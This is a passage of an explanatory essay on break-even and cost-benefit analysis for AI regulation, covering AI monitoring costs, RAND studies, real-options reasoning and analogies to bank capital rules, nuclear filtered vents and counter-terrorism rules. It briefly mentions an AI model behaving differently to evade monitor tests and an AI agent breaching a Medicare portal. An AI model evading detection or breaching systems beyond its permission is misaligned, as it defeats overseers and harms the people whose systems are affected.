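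The Congressional Review Act also lets Congress cancel a recent rule without an assessment. Graham and Noe count 42 such cancellations between 1996 and early February 2026, 38 of them signed by Trump. Congress must accept or reject the whole rule, so it can't remove only an expensive section. After a cancellation, the agency can't issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law. Congress could cancel a rule on AI this way even if the rule's benefits far exceeded its costs.

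States have a similar gap. California requires a detailed economic assessment when an agency proposes a major regulation, which is why its privacy rules have one. SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI models, went through the legislature, so it needed only the usual estimates of its cost to the state.

The European Commission assesses the impact of its proposed laws, but lawmakers can change the proposals afterwards. Its assessment of the AI Act dates from April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The European Parliament and the member states later added duties for general-purpose models, including extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The 2021 assessment therefore doesn't cover the part of the Act that applies most directly to the largest AI developers.

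## How would a corrected assessment be done?

Official handbooks don't include a method for valuing a small chance of catastrophe. Analysts can instead use break-even analysis to calculate how much risk a safety measure would have to remove to be worth its cost.

Suppose a measure costs C a year and guards against a loss of size L. If it reduces the yearly chance of that loss by p, it saves p × L in expected losses. It breaks even when p × L equals C, so

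required cut in probability = C / L

A measure that costs $2 million a year and guards against a $100 million loss breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of that loss by 2 percentage points, for example from 5% to 3%.

### Monitoring at $44 billion a year

Barclays' estimate of what monitoring would cost the AI industry in 2027 was $44 billion. The cut in risk that would justify this cost depends on which loss the monitoring is meant to prevent:

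| Loss | Size | Required cut in its yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| A large accident | $100 billion | 44 percentage points |
| A very large accident | $5 trillion | 0.88 points |
| The deaths of 330 million Americans | $3.3 quadrillion | About 0.0013 points, or 1 in 75,000 |

The last row values each life at $10 million, as Jones did.

Monitoring can't remove more risk than there is, so it can pass the test in the first row only if the accident it guards against has at least a 44% chance of happening each year. In the second row, the chance must be at least 0.88%. If it is only 0.1%, preventing the accident altogether would save $5 billion a year, far less than $44 billion. In the third row, a tiny reduction in risk is enough.

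The third row also compares a worldwide cost, $44 billion, with American deaths only. Counting both for Americans or both for the world would make monitoring easier to justify. If Americans bore 60% of the cost, they would pay $26.4 billion, and the required cut would fall to 1 in 125,000. If the analyst instead kept the full cost and counted all 8.2 billion people at $10 million each, it would fall to about 1 in 1.9 million. Some analysts use lower values for people in poorer countries. With a world average of $2 million, the required cut would be about 1 in 370,000.

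The cost estimate also needs correcting. Suppose $6 billion of the $44 billion is extra profit for chipmakers and cloud companies, which is a transfer, and that staff time and delays to users add $10 billion that Barclays left out. The social cost is then $48 billion, and the required cut in the probability of a $5 trillion accident rises from 0.88 to 0.96 percentage points. But if monitoring also prevents $18 billion a year of smaller losses, reducing the risk of the large accident only has to justify the remaining $30 billion, and the required cut falls to 0.6 points.

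For losses that can happen more than once a year, the result is a number of events. CrowdStrike's faulty update cost about $13 billion worldwide. If monitoring's only benefit were preventing failures of that size, it would have to prevent about 3.4 of them every year.

The cost and the probability must also cover the same period. Ten years of monitoring at $44 billion a year costs $440 billion, ignoring discounting, and to break even it would have to cut the chance of a $5 trillion accident during the decade by 8.8 percentage points. Comparing one year's cost with a decade's risk would lower that threshold to 0.88 points and make monitoring look ten times as cost-effective as it is. Jones's model contains a similar mismatch.

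### Whether the measure achieves the cut

Break-even analysis can't show whether a measure achieves the required cut. If AI companies spent $44 billion a year repainting their data centres, the required cut would be the same as for monitoring. A useless measure wouldn't meet even a requirement as small as 1 in 75,000, and a harmful one would increase the risk.

The analyst therefore needs separate evidence about how well the measure works. It helps to break the effect into steps. Suppose half of the routes to a $5 trillion accident pass through monitored systems, the monitor notices 60% of the dangerous actions there, and staff stop 80% of those in time. Monitoring then removes

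0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24% of the risk

To achieve a cut of 0.88 points, the measure would have to guard against a yearly risk of about 3.7%. Someone who thinks that risk is 1% has a clear reason to reject the measure at this price. Anyone who disputes the 60% figure can test the monitor, although tests may overstate its performance if a model behaves differently when evading detection.

Insurers could help estimate the other numbers if the US government made them price imagined AI disasters, as Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*. They would have to price each disaster twice, with and without a safeguard, to show what the safeguard achieves.

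Another option is to ask experts about policies, but they may not agree much on what to do. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 US experts in three rounds on 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts were not optimistic about the feasibility or desirability of most of the measures, and became more sceptical with each round. They answered in January and February 2025, before the breaches of 2026, so they might answer differently now. Their doubts were also about whether governments could and should adopt the measures, not about how much risk adopting them would remove.

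### RAND's break-even studies

RAND has applied this reasoning to AI in two studies. The first, Jackson and David Frelinger's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, was published in October 2025. RAND's research listing *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* describes the report as exploring "what must be true" for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

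Jackson and Frelinger based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. According to Jackson, the damage ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more, but even the largest fell well short of a national or global catastrophe. These losses can justify cheap precautions, but they would have to be very frequent to justify expensive ones. A $10 million measure breaks even if it cuts the chance of a $1 billion incident by 1 percentage point. Monitoring at $44 billion a year would have to prevent 44 such incidents every year to break even.

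Measures that limit the damage need a different calculation from measures that prevent the accident. If an accident has a yearly chance P and a measure reduces its damage by D, the measure is worth P × D a year. Suppose a hospital network has a 5% yearly chance of an AI failure that would cost it and its patients $1 billion. Backup systems that reduce the damage to $400 million are worth 5% of $600 million, or $30 million a year.

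Prevention and mitigation also affect each other's value. If better testing halves the chance of the failure to 2.5%, the backups are worth only $15 million a year. If they cost $20 million, they are worth buying without the testing but not with it. An analyst who assessed each measure separately against the original 5% risk would overstate their combined benefit.

In March 2026, RAND published its second study, on a $10 billion national investment in research to make AI trustworthy, safe and secure. The discussion website Society Speaks summarizes the study in *Realitätsprüfung einer großen nationalen F&E-Investition in KI-Vertrauenswürdigkeit, Sicherheit und Schutz* (2026) ("Reality check of a large national R&D investment in AI trustworthiness, safety and security"). The researchers used break-even analysis to test whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions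 about AI's risks, benefits and costs. This is more useful than a single answer because readers can look for the assumptions closest to their own.

To break even, $10 billion of research that guards against a single $100 billion accident must cut the chance of that accident by 10 percentage points over the whole time the research remains useful. For a $5 trillion accident, the required cut is 0.2 points. These thresholds apply to the average result, so if the research has only a 20% chance of producing anything useful, it must cut the risk by five times as much when it succeeds, or 1 point for the larger accident.

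Research can also pay for itself without preventing any accidents, by making safeguards cheaper. If the industry really spent $44 billion a year on monitoring and the research cut that by a quarter, companies would save $11 billion in the first year. The research should get credit only for savings that companies would not have found themselves, and they sometimes do find them, as Anthropic did with its cheaper classifiers. If companies would have made the same improvement two years later, the government's research should get credit for only two years of savings.

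### Rules as options

A government can adopt a rule, see what happens and then change it, but a break-even calculation treats the decision as a one-time choice. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard working paper, recommend treating AI regulation as an investment with "real options". In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to change a project later. For a rule on AI, the options are to delay, expand, revise or abandon it.

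Suppose a rule would cost $4 billion in its first year and $40 billion over the following ten years. There is a 30% chance that the danger is serious, in which case the rule prevents $10 billion of losses in the first year and $90 billion afterwards. Otherwise the danger is minor, and the rule prevents only $1 billion of losses in the first year and $9 billion afterwards. After a year, the government will know whether the danger is serious or minor.

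| In $ billion | If the danger is serious (30%) | If it is minor (70%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent rule now | +56 | −34 | −7.0 |
| Adopt it now and drop it after a year if the danger is minor | +56 | −3 | +14.7 |
| Wait a year and adopt it only if the danger is serious | +50 | 0 | +15.0 |

The permanent rule fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, with a net value of −$7 billion. The same rule is worth $14.7 billion if it can be dropped later, so the right to drop it is worth $21.7 billion. Waiting to adopt the rule is slightly better still, because its first year costs more than it is expected to save.

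But waiting is only better if the government learns just as much without the rule. Suppose it can find out how serious the danger is only from the incident reports that the rule requires. After a year of waiting, it would know no more than before. It would expect a rule costing $40 billion to prevent $33.3 billion of losses, so it would probably never adopt it. Waiting would be worth nothing, while adopting the rule now would still be worth $14.7 billion.

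People who use the same theory reach opposite conclusions mainly because they disagree about whether problems become visible by themselves. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* applies real options theory to AI bills and concludes that lawmakers should often wait to see where problems arise instead of rushing to keep up with the technology. In the example, that is right if problems become visible by themselves, but they don't always. After OpenAI's agent breached the Medicare portal, 83 days passed before anyone told Australia.

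Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, studied the same question for delays to AI itself and found that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn only when people use AI in the real world, that generally favours faster adoption, because a delay would also postpone the learning. This is a strong objection to a delay in which nobody does any research. But regulators may be learning from losses to outsiders who never agreed to take part, and some losses are too large to learn from afterwards.

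An option to drop a rule also has little value if the government won't use it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rule stays in force even when the danger turns out to be minor, because officials or the companies that sell compliance services defend it. The expected result of adopting it now then falls from $14.7 billion to about $3.9 billion. An expiry date could help, since officials would have to make a case for keeping the rule, but a useful rule might expire because lawmakers are busy with something else.

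### The case for precaution

Gibson and Tang think policymakers should err on the side of caution, because AI might cause significant and even near-existential harm. This is a form of the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a serious danger before scientists are certain about it. The options framework supports this caution when the harm is harder to undo than the rule. In the example, if a serious danger would cause $30 billion of losses in the first year instead of $10 billion, adopting the rule now would be worth $20.7 billion, compared with $15 billion for waiting.

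Gibson and Tang are cautious in this way too, but they are also willing to reopen decisions. They want governments to keep monitoring the technology and the effects of their rules. They also suggest learning from environmental regulation by developing a standard measure of regulatory risk and more rigorous ways to reason about effects that nobody can put in dollars. A standard measure could help a regulator compare, say, a testing rule with a waiting period, though people would first have to agree on how to measure the risk.

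*Radical Optionality*, an essay on preparing governments for AI that could transform society, warns that strict precautionary rules could drive development to countries with less oversight and delay solutions to pressing social problems. It recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate competently later. A government would pay for staff, information and legal powers now, but use them only if necessary. That spending could be worthwhile if the danger becomes clear early enough, but otherwise a government that has spent years preparing may still act too late.

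Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that moderate versions of the two principles are compatible. Both require a regulator to weigh two possible errors: blocking a technology that would have been safe, and allowing one that turns out to be harmful. When one error is expected to cause much greater losses than the other, the regulator should avoid that error. When the expected losses are closer, the regulator should allow limited use and monitor it closely. The question of standing remains, because the size of each loss depends on whose losses the regulator counts.

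Some policies are worth having under almost any view of the risk. IFP, a think tank, proposes 23 measures to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It chose policies that would barely slow the spread of existing AI and would have some benefit even if the feared risks proved unlikely. In the break-even calculation, such policies have a low C and some benefits that don't depend on a disaster, so they need to reduce the risk only slightly to break even, though they may not reduce it by much more than that.

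### Bank capital after the 2008 crisis

Regulators faced a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis. They wanted banks to fund more of their lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Capital is expensive for banks, which may pass the cost on to borrowers. But it makes another crisis less likely, which mostly benefits people outside the bank.

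In June 2010, the Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, estimated that the planned reforms would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3.1% lower by 2015 than without them. The Institute didn't subtract the value of avoided crises.

That August, official economists published a much lower estimate in BIS's *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital* (2010). They found that each percentage point of extra capital, introduced over four years, would lower GDP by at most about 0.19%, with the largest loss four and a half years after the start. The G24, a group of developing countries, pointed out in a policy brief (2010) that this estimate also covered only costs. But regulators released it on the same day as a second report that included the benefits.

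That report was the Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital* (2010). The Basel Committee sets international standards for banks. It found that a country typically had a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years, and that the median estimate of the total output lost was 63% of a year's GDP. Raising capital from 7% to 8% of banks' risk-weighted assets would cut the yearly chance of a crisis from about 4.6% to 3.0%. The expected benefit was therefore

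1.6% × 63% ≈ 1.0% of GDP a year

The extra capital cost about 0.09% of GDP a year, so it would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.14 percentage points, less than a tenth of the estimated effect.

If the 3.1% loss of output estimated by the industry had been permanent, the reforms would have had to cut the chance of a crisis by 4.9 points a year, which is more than the whole risk. So the regulators couldn't settle the argument just by including avoided crises. They also needed a better estimate of the cost.

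The Basel Committee probably overestimated the cost. It assumed that banks would pass the whole cost on to borrowers and that shareholders would demand the same return as before, even though a bank with more capital is a safer investment. Its estimate of the benefit was much less certain. The typical loss from a crisis ranges from 19% of a year's GDP, if crises do no permanent damage to the economy, to 158%, if the permanent damage is large. Even with a 19% loss, the benefit of raising the capital ratio from 7% to 8% is about 0.3% of GDP, more than three times the cost.

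Each further increase in capital reduces the chance of a crisis by less. Going from 13% to 14% would cut the yearly chance by only about 0.1 percentage points, a benefit worth 0.06% of GDP, and would cost 0.09% of GDP. An analyst who looked only at the average benefit of the whole package would miss that this increase costs more than it is worth.

Regulators settled on 7%, much less than 13%. According to The Global Treasurer's *Basel Committee Announces Higher Global Minimum Capital Standards* (2010), they raised the minimum for common equity, the strongest form of capital, from 2% to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%. The older minimum used a looser definition of capital, so the real increase was larger than the change in percentages.

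Both sides had an interest in the result. Banks were estimating the cost of rules they would have to follow, and regulators were assessing their own proposal. According to American Banker's *Reports Dispute Claims New Basel Standards Will Hurt Economy*, regulators presented their reports as refuting claims that the new standards would harm the economy. But the Basel Committee published its assumptions, so other economists could change them and see how the results changed.

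An AI regulator could copy the Basel Committee's method, but it wouldn't have comparable evidence. The committee had records of dozens of banking crises in many countries. An AI regulator would have some data on breaches and fraud, but none on a $5 trillion accident.

### Filtered vents after Fukushima

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide about a danger for which it had very few examples. After three reactors melted down at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011, the NRC considered filtered vents for 31 American reactors of similar design. The vent lets gas out of the building around a reactor before pressure breaks the building open, and the filter traps most of the radioactive particles.

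In November 2012, the NRC's staff recommended filtered vents, at about $15 million per reactor. An unfiltered vent that could still work during a meltdown would cost about $2 million. The staff acknowledged that the benefits they could measure in dollars didn't justify the filters. They based their recommendation on other reasons, such as uncertainty about how a severe accident would develop and the value of an extra layer of protection.

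A rough break-even calculation shows why the dollar figures fell short. The staff put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 50,000 per reactor each year. Over 25 years, that is 1 in 2,000, so a $15 million filter must prevent

$15 million × 2,000 = $30 billion

of damage per meltdown, without discounting. In 2016, Japan's government estimated the cost of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion, or about $190 billion. About ¥8 trillion of that was for dismantling the plant, which filters wouldn't have avoided. The rest comes to roughly $40 billion for each reactor that melted down. A filter would therefore have to prevent about three quarters of the damage outside the plant in an accident on that scale, which is possible but demanding.

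The NRC's usual boundary made this much harder, because its standard analysis counted harm only within 50 miles of the plant. The analysis also valued radiation exposure using a figure from 1995, which the NRC later more than doubled, and didn't count what the rest of the country might lose if the public demanded the closure of other reactors. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and spent more than ¥3 trillion a year on extra imported fuel. People in Osaka, hundreds of miles from the accident, paid higher electricity bills.

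In March 2013, the commissioners required vents that would work during a meltdown and asked for more study of the filters. In August 2015, they decided not to require filters. By then, the staff's analysis suggested that pumping water into the damaged reactor building would trap much of the radioactive material anyway, so a filter would add little.

The NRC was right to compare alternatives and to keep the filter as an option while it learned more. If it had required filters at once, the industry might have spent about $465 million on equipment that a cheaper method largely replaced. But any meltdown during the delay could have released more radiation. The narrow boundary was the weaker part of the NRC's approach. The staff could only make up for it by adding qualitative reasons, and nobody could tell how many dollars those reasons were worth.

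### Counter-terrorism rules

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security often used break-even analysis to assess its rules because it couldn't predict terrorist attacks. One of these rules required travellers entering the country by land to carry a passport or similar document. Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of RAND analysed it in 2008 in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

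The expected loss from terrorism in the United States was estimated with an insurance industry model at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how deaths and injuries were valued. To be worth its cost, the rule would have to reduce that loss by 7% to 13%, which implies a cost of about $350 million a year. The required reduction would be 14–26% if the true risk were half as large, and 3.5–6.6% if it were twice as large.

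This presented the problem honestly, because it showed how much the result depended on the level of risk and the value of a life. It did not establish whether checking documents at the border could stop 7% of terrorism losses.

The method can also give several rules credit for stopping the same attack. If 15 rules each need to remove 7% of the risk, together they must remove 105%, which is impossible, even though each rule could look reasonable when assessed alone. AI rules could have the same problem if separate analyses of monitoring, testing, licensing and waiting periods each compared the cost of the measure with the same catastrophe. An analyst can avoid this by ranking the measures and assessing each one against the risk that the earlier ones leave.

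In 2008, Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated how well two aviation security measures worked. They assumed that, without new measures, attacks like those of 2001 would kill an average of 300 people a year. Stronger cockpit doors cost $40 million a year and, by their estimate, removed about a sixth of that risk, saving 50 lives a year at $800,000 each. Air marshals cost $900 million a year and removed about a sixtieth of the risk, saving five lives a year at $180 million each.

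If saving a life is valued at $10 million, the cockpit doors are easily worth their cost and the air marshals are not. The two percentages were judgements, and the calculation counted only deaths, although the 2001 attacks also caused enormous economic losses. But even if the marshals had been ten times as effective as Stewart and Mueller thought, they would still have cost $18 million per life saved. Readers can use these figures to check how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision, which they can't do when the analyst gives only a required cut.

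A terrorist who can't get through a cockpit door may attack a train instead, so the total risk falls by less than the risk to aircraft. Similarly, an attacker blocked by a safeguard on one company's model may switch to another model. A break-even calculation should therefore use the probability that anyone suffers the loss by any route, not only through the protected product.

### What a published estimate should state

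Most of the mistakes in published estimates would be easier to notice if each estimate came with six pieces of information. Here they are for Barclays' $44 billion:

| What to state | Barclays' estimate |
|---|---|
| Who is counted | AI companies worldwide, but not their users or outsiders |
| Baseline | No monitoring, although some companies already monitored part of their work |
| Gross or net | Gross, with no avoided losses subtracted |
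| Transfers | Includes extra profit for companies that supply computing |
| Tail | No large accidents included |
| Period | One year, 2027 |

A company could give the same information in a few sentences. For example, a developer might report that monitoring beyond what it did in 2026 added $30 million to its computing and staff costs in 2027. It would describe this as a gross cost that includes about $4 million of extra profit for suppliers and excludes delays to users and losses to outsiders. Subtracting the suppliers' profit, which is a transfer, leaves $26 million. The developer could add that, to be justified, the extra monitoring would have to cut the yearly chance of a $5 trillion accident by about 1 in 190,000. It could also publish the test results that led it to think the monitoring achieves this.
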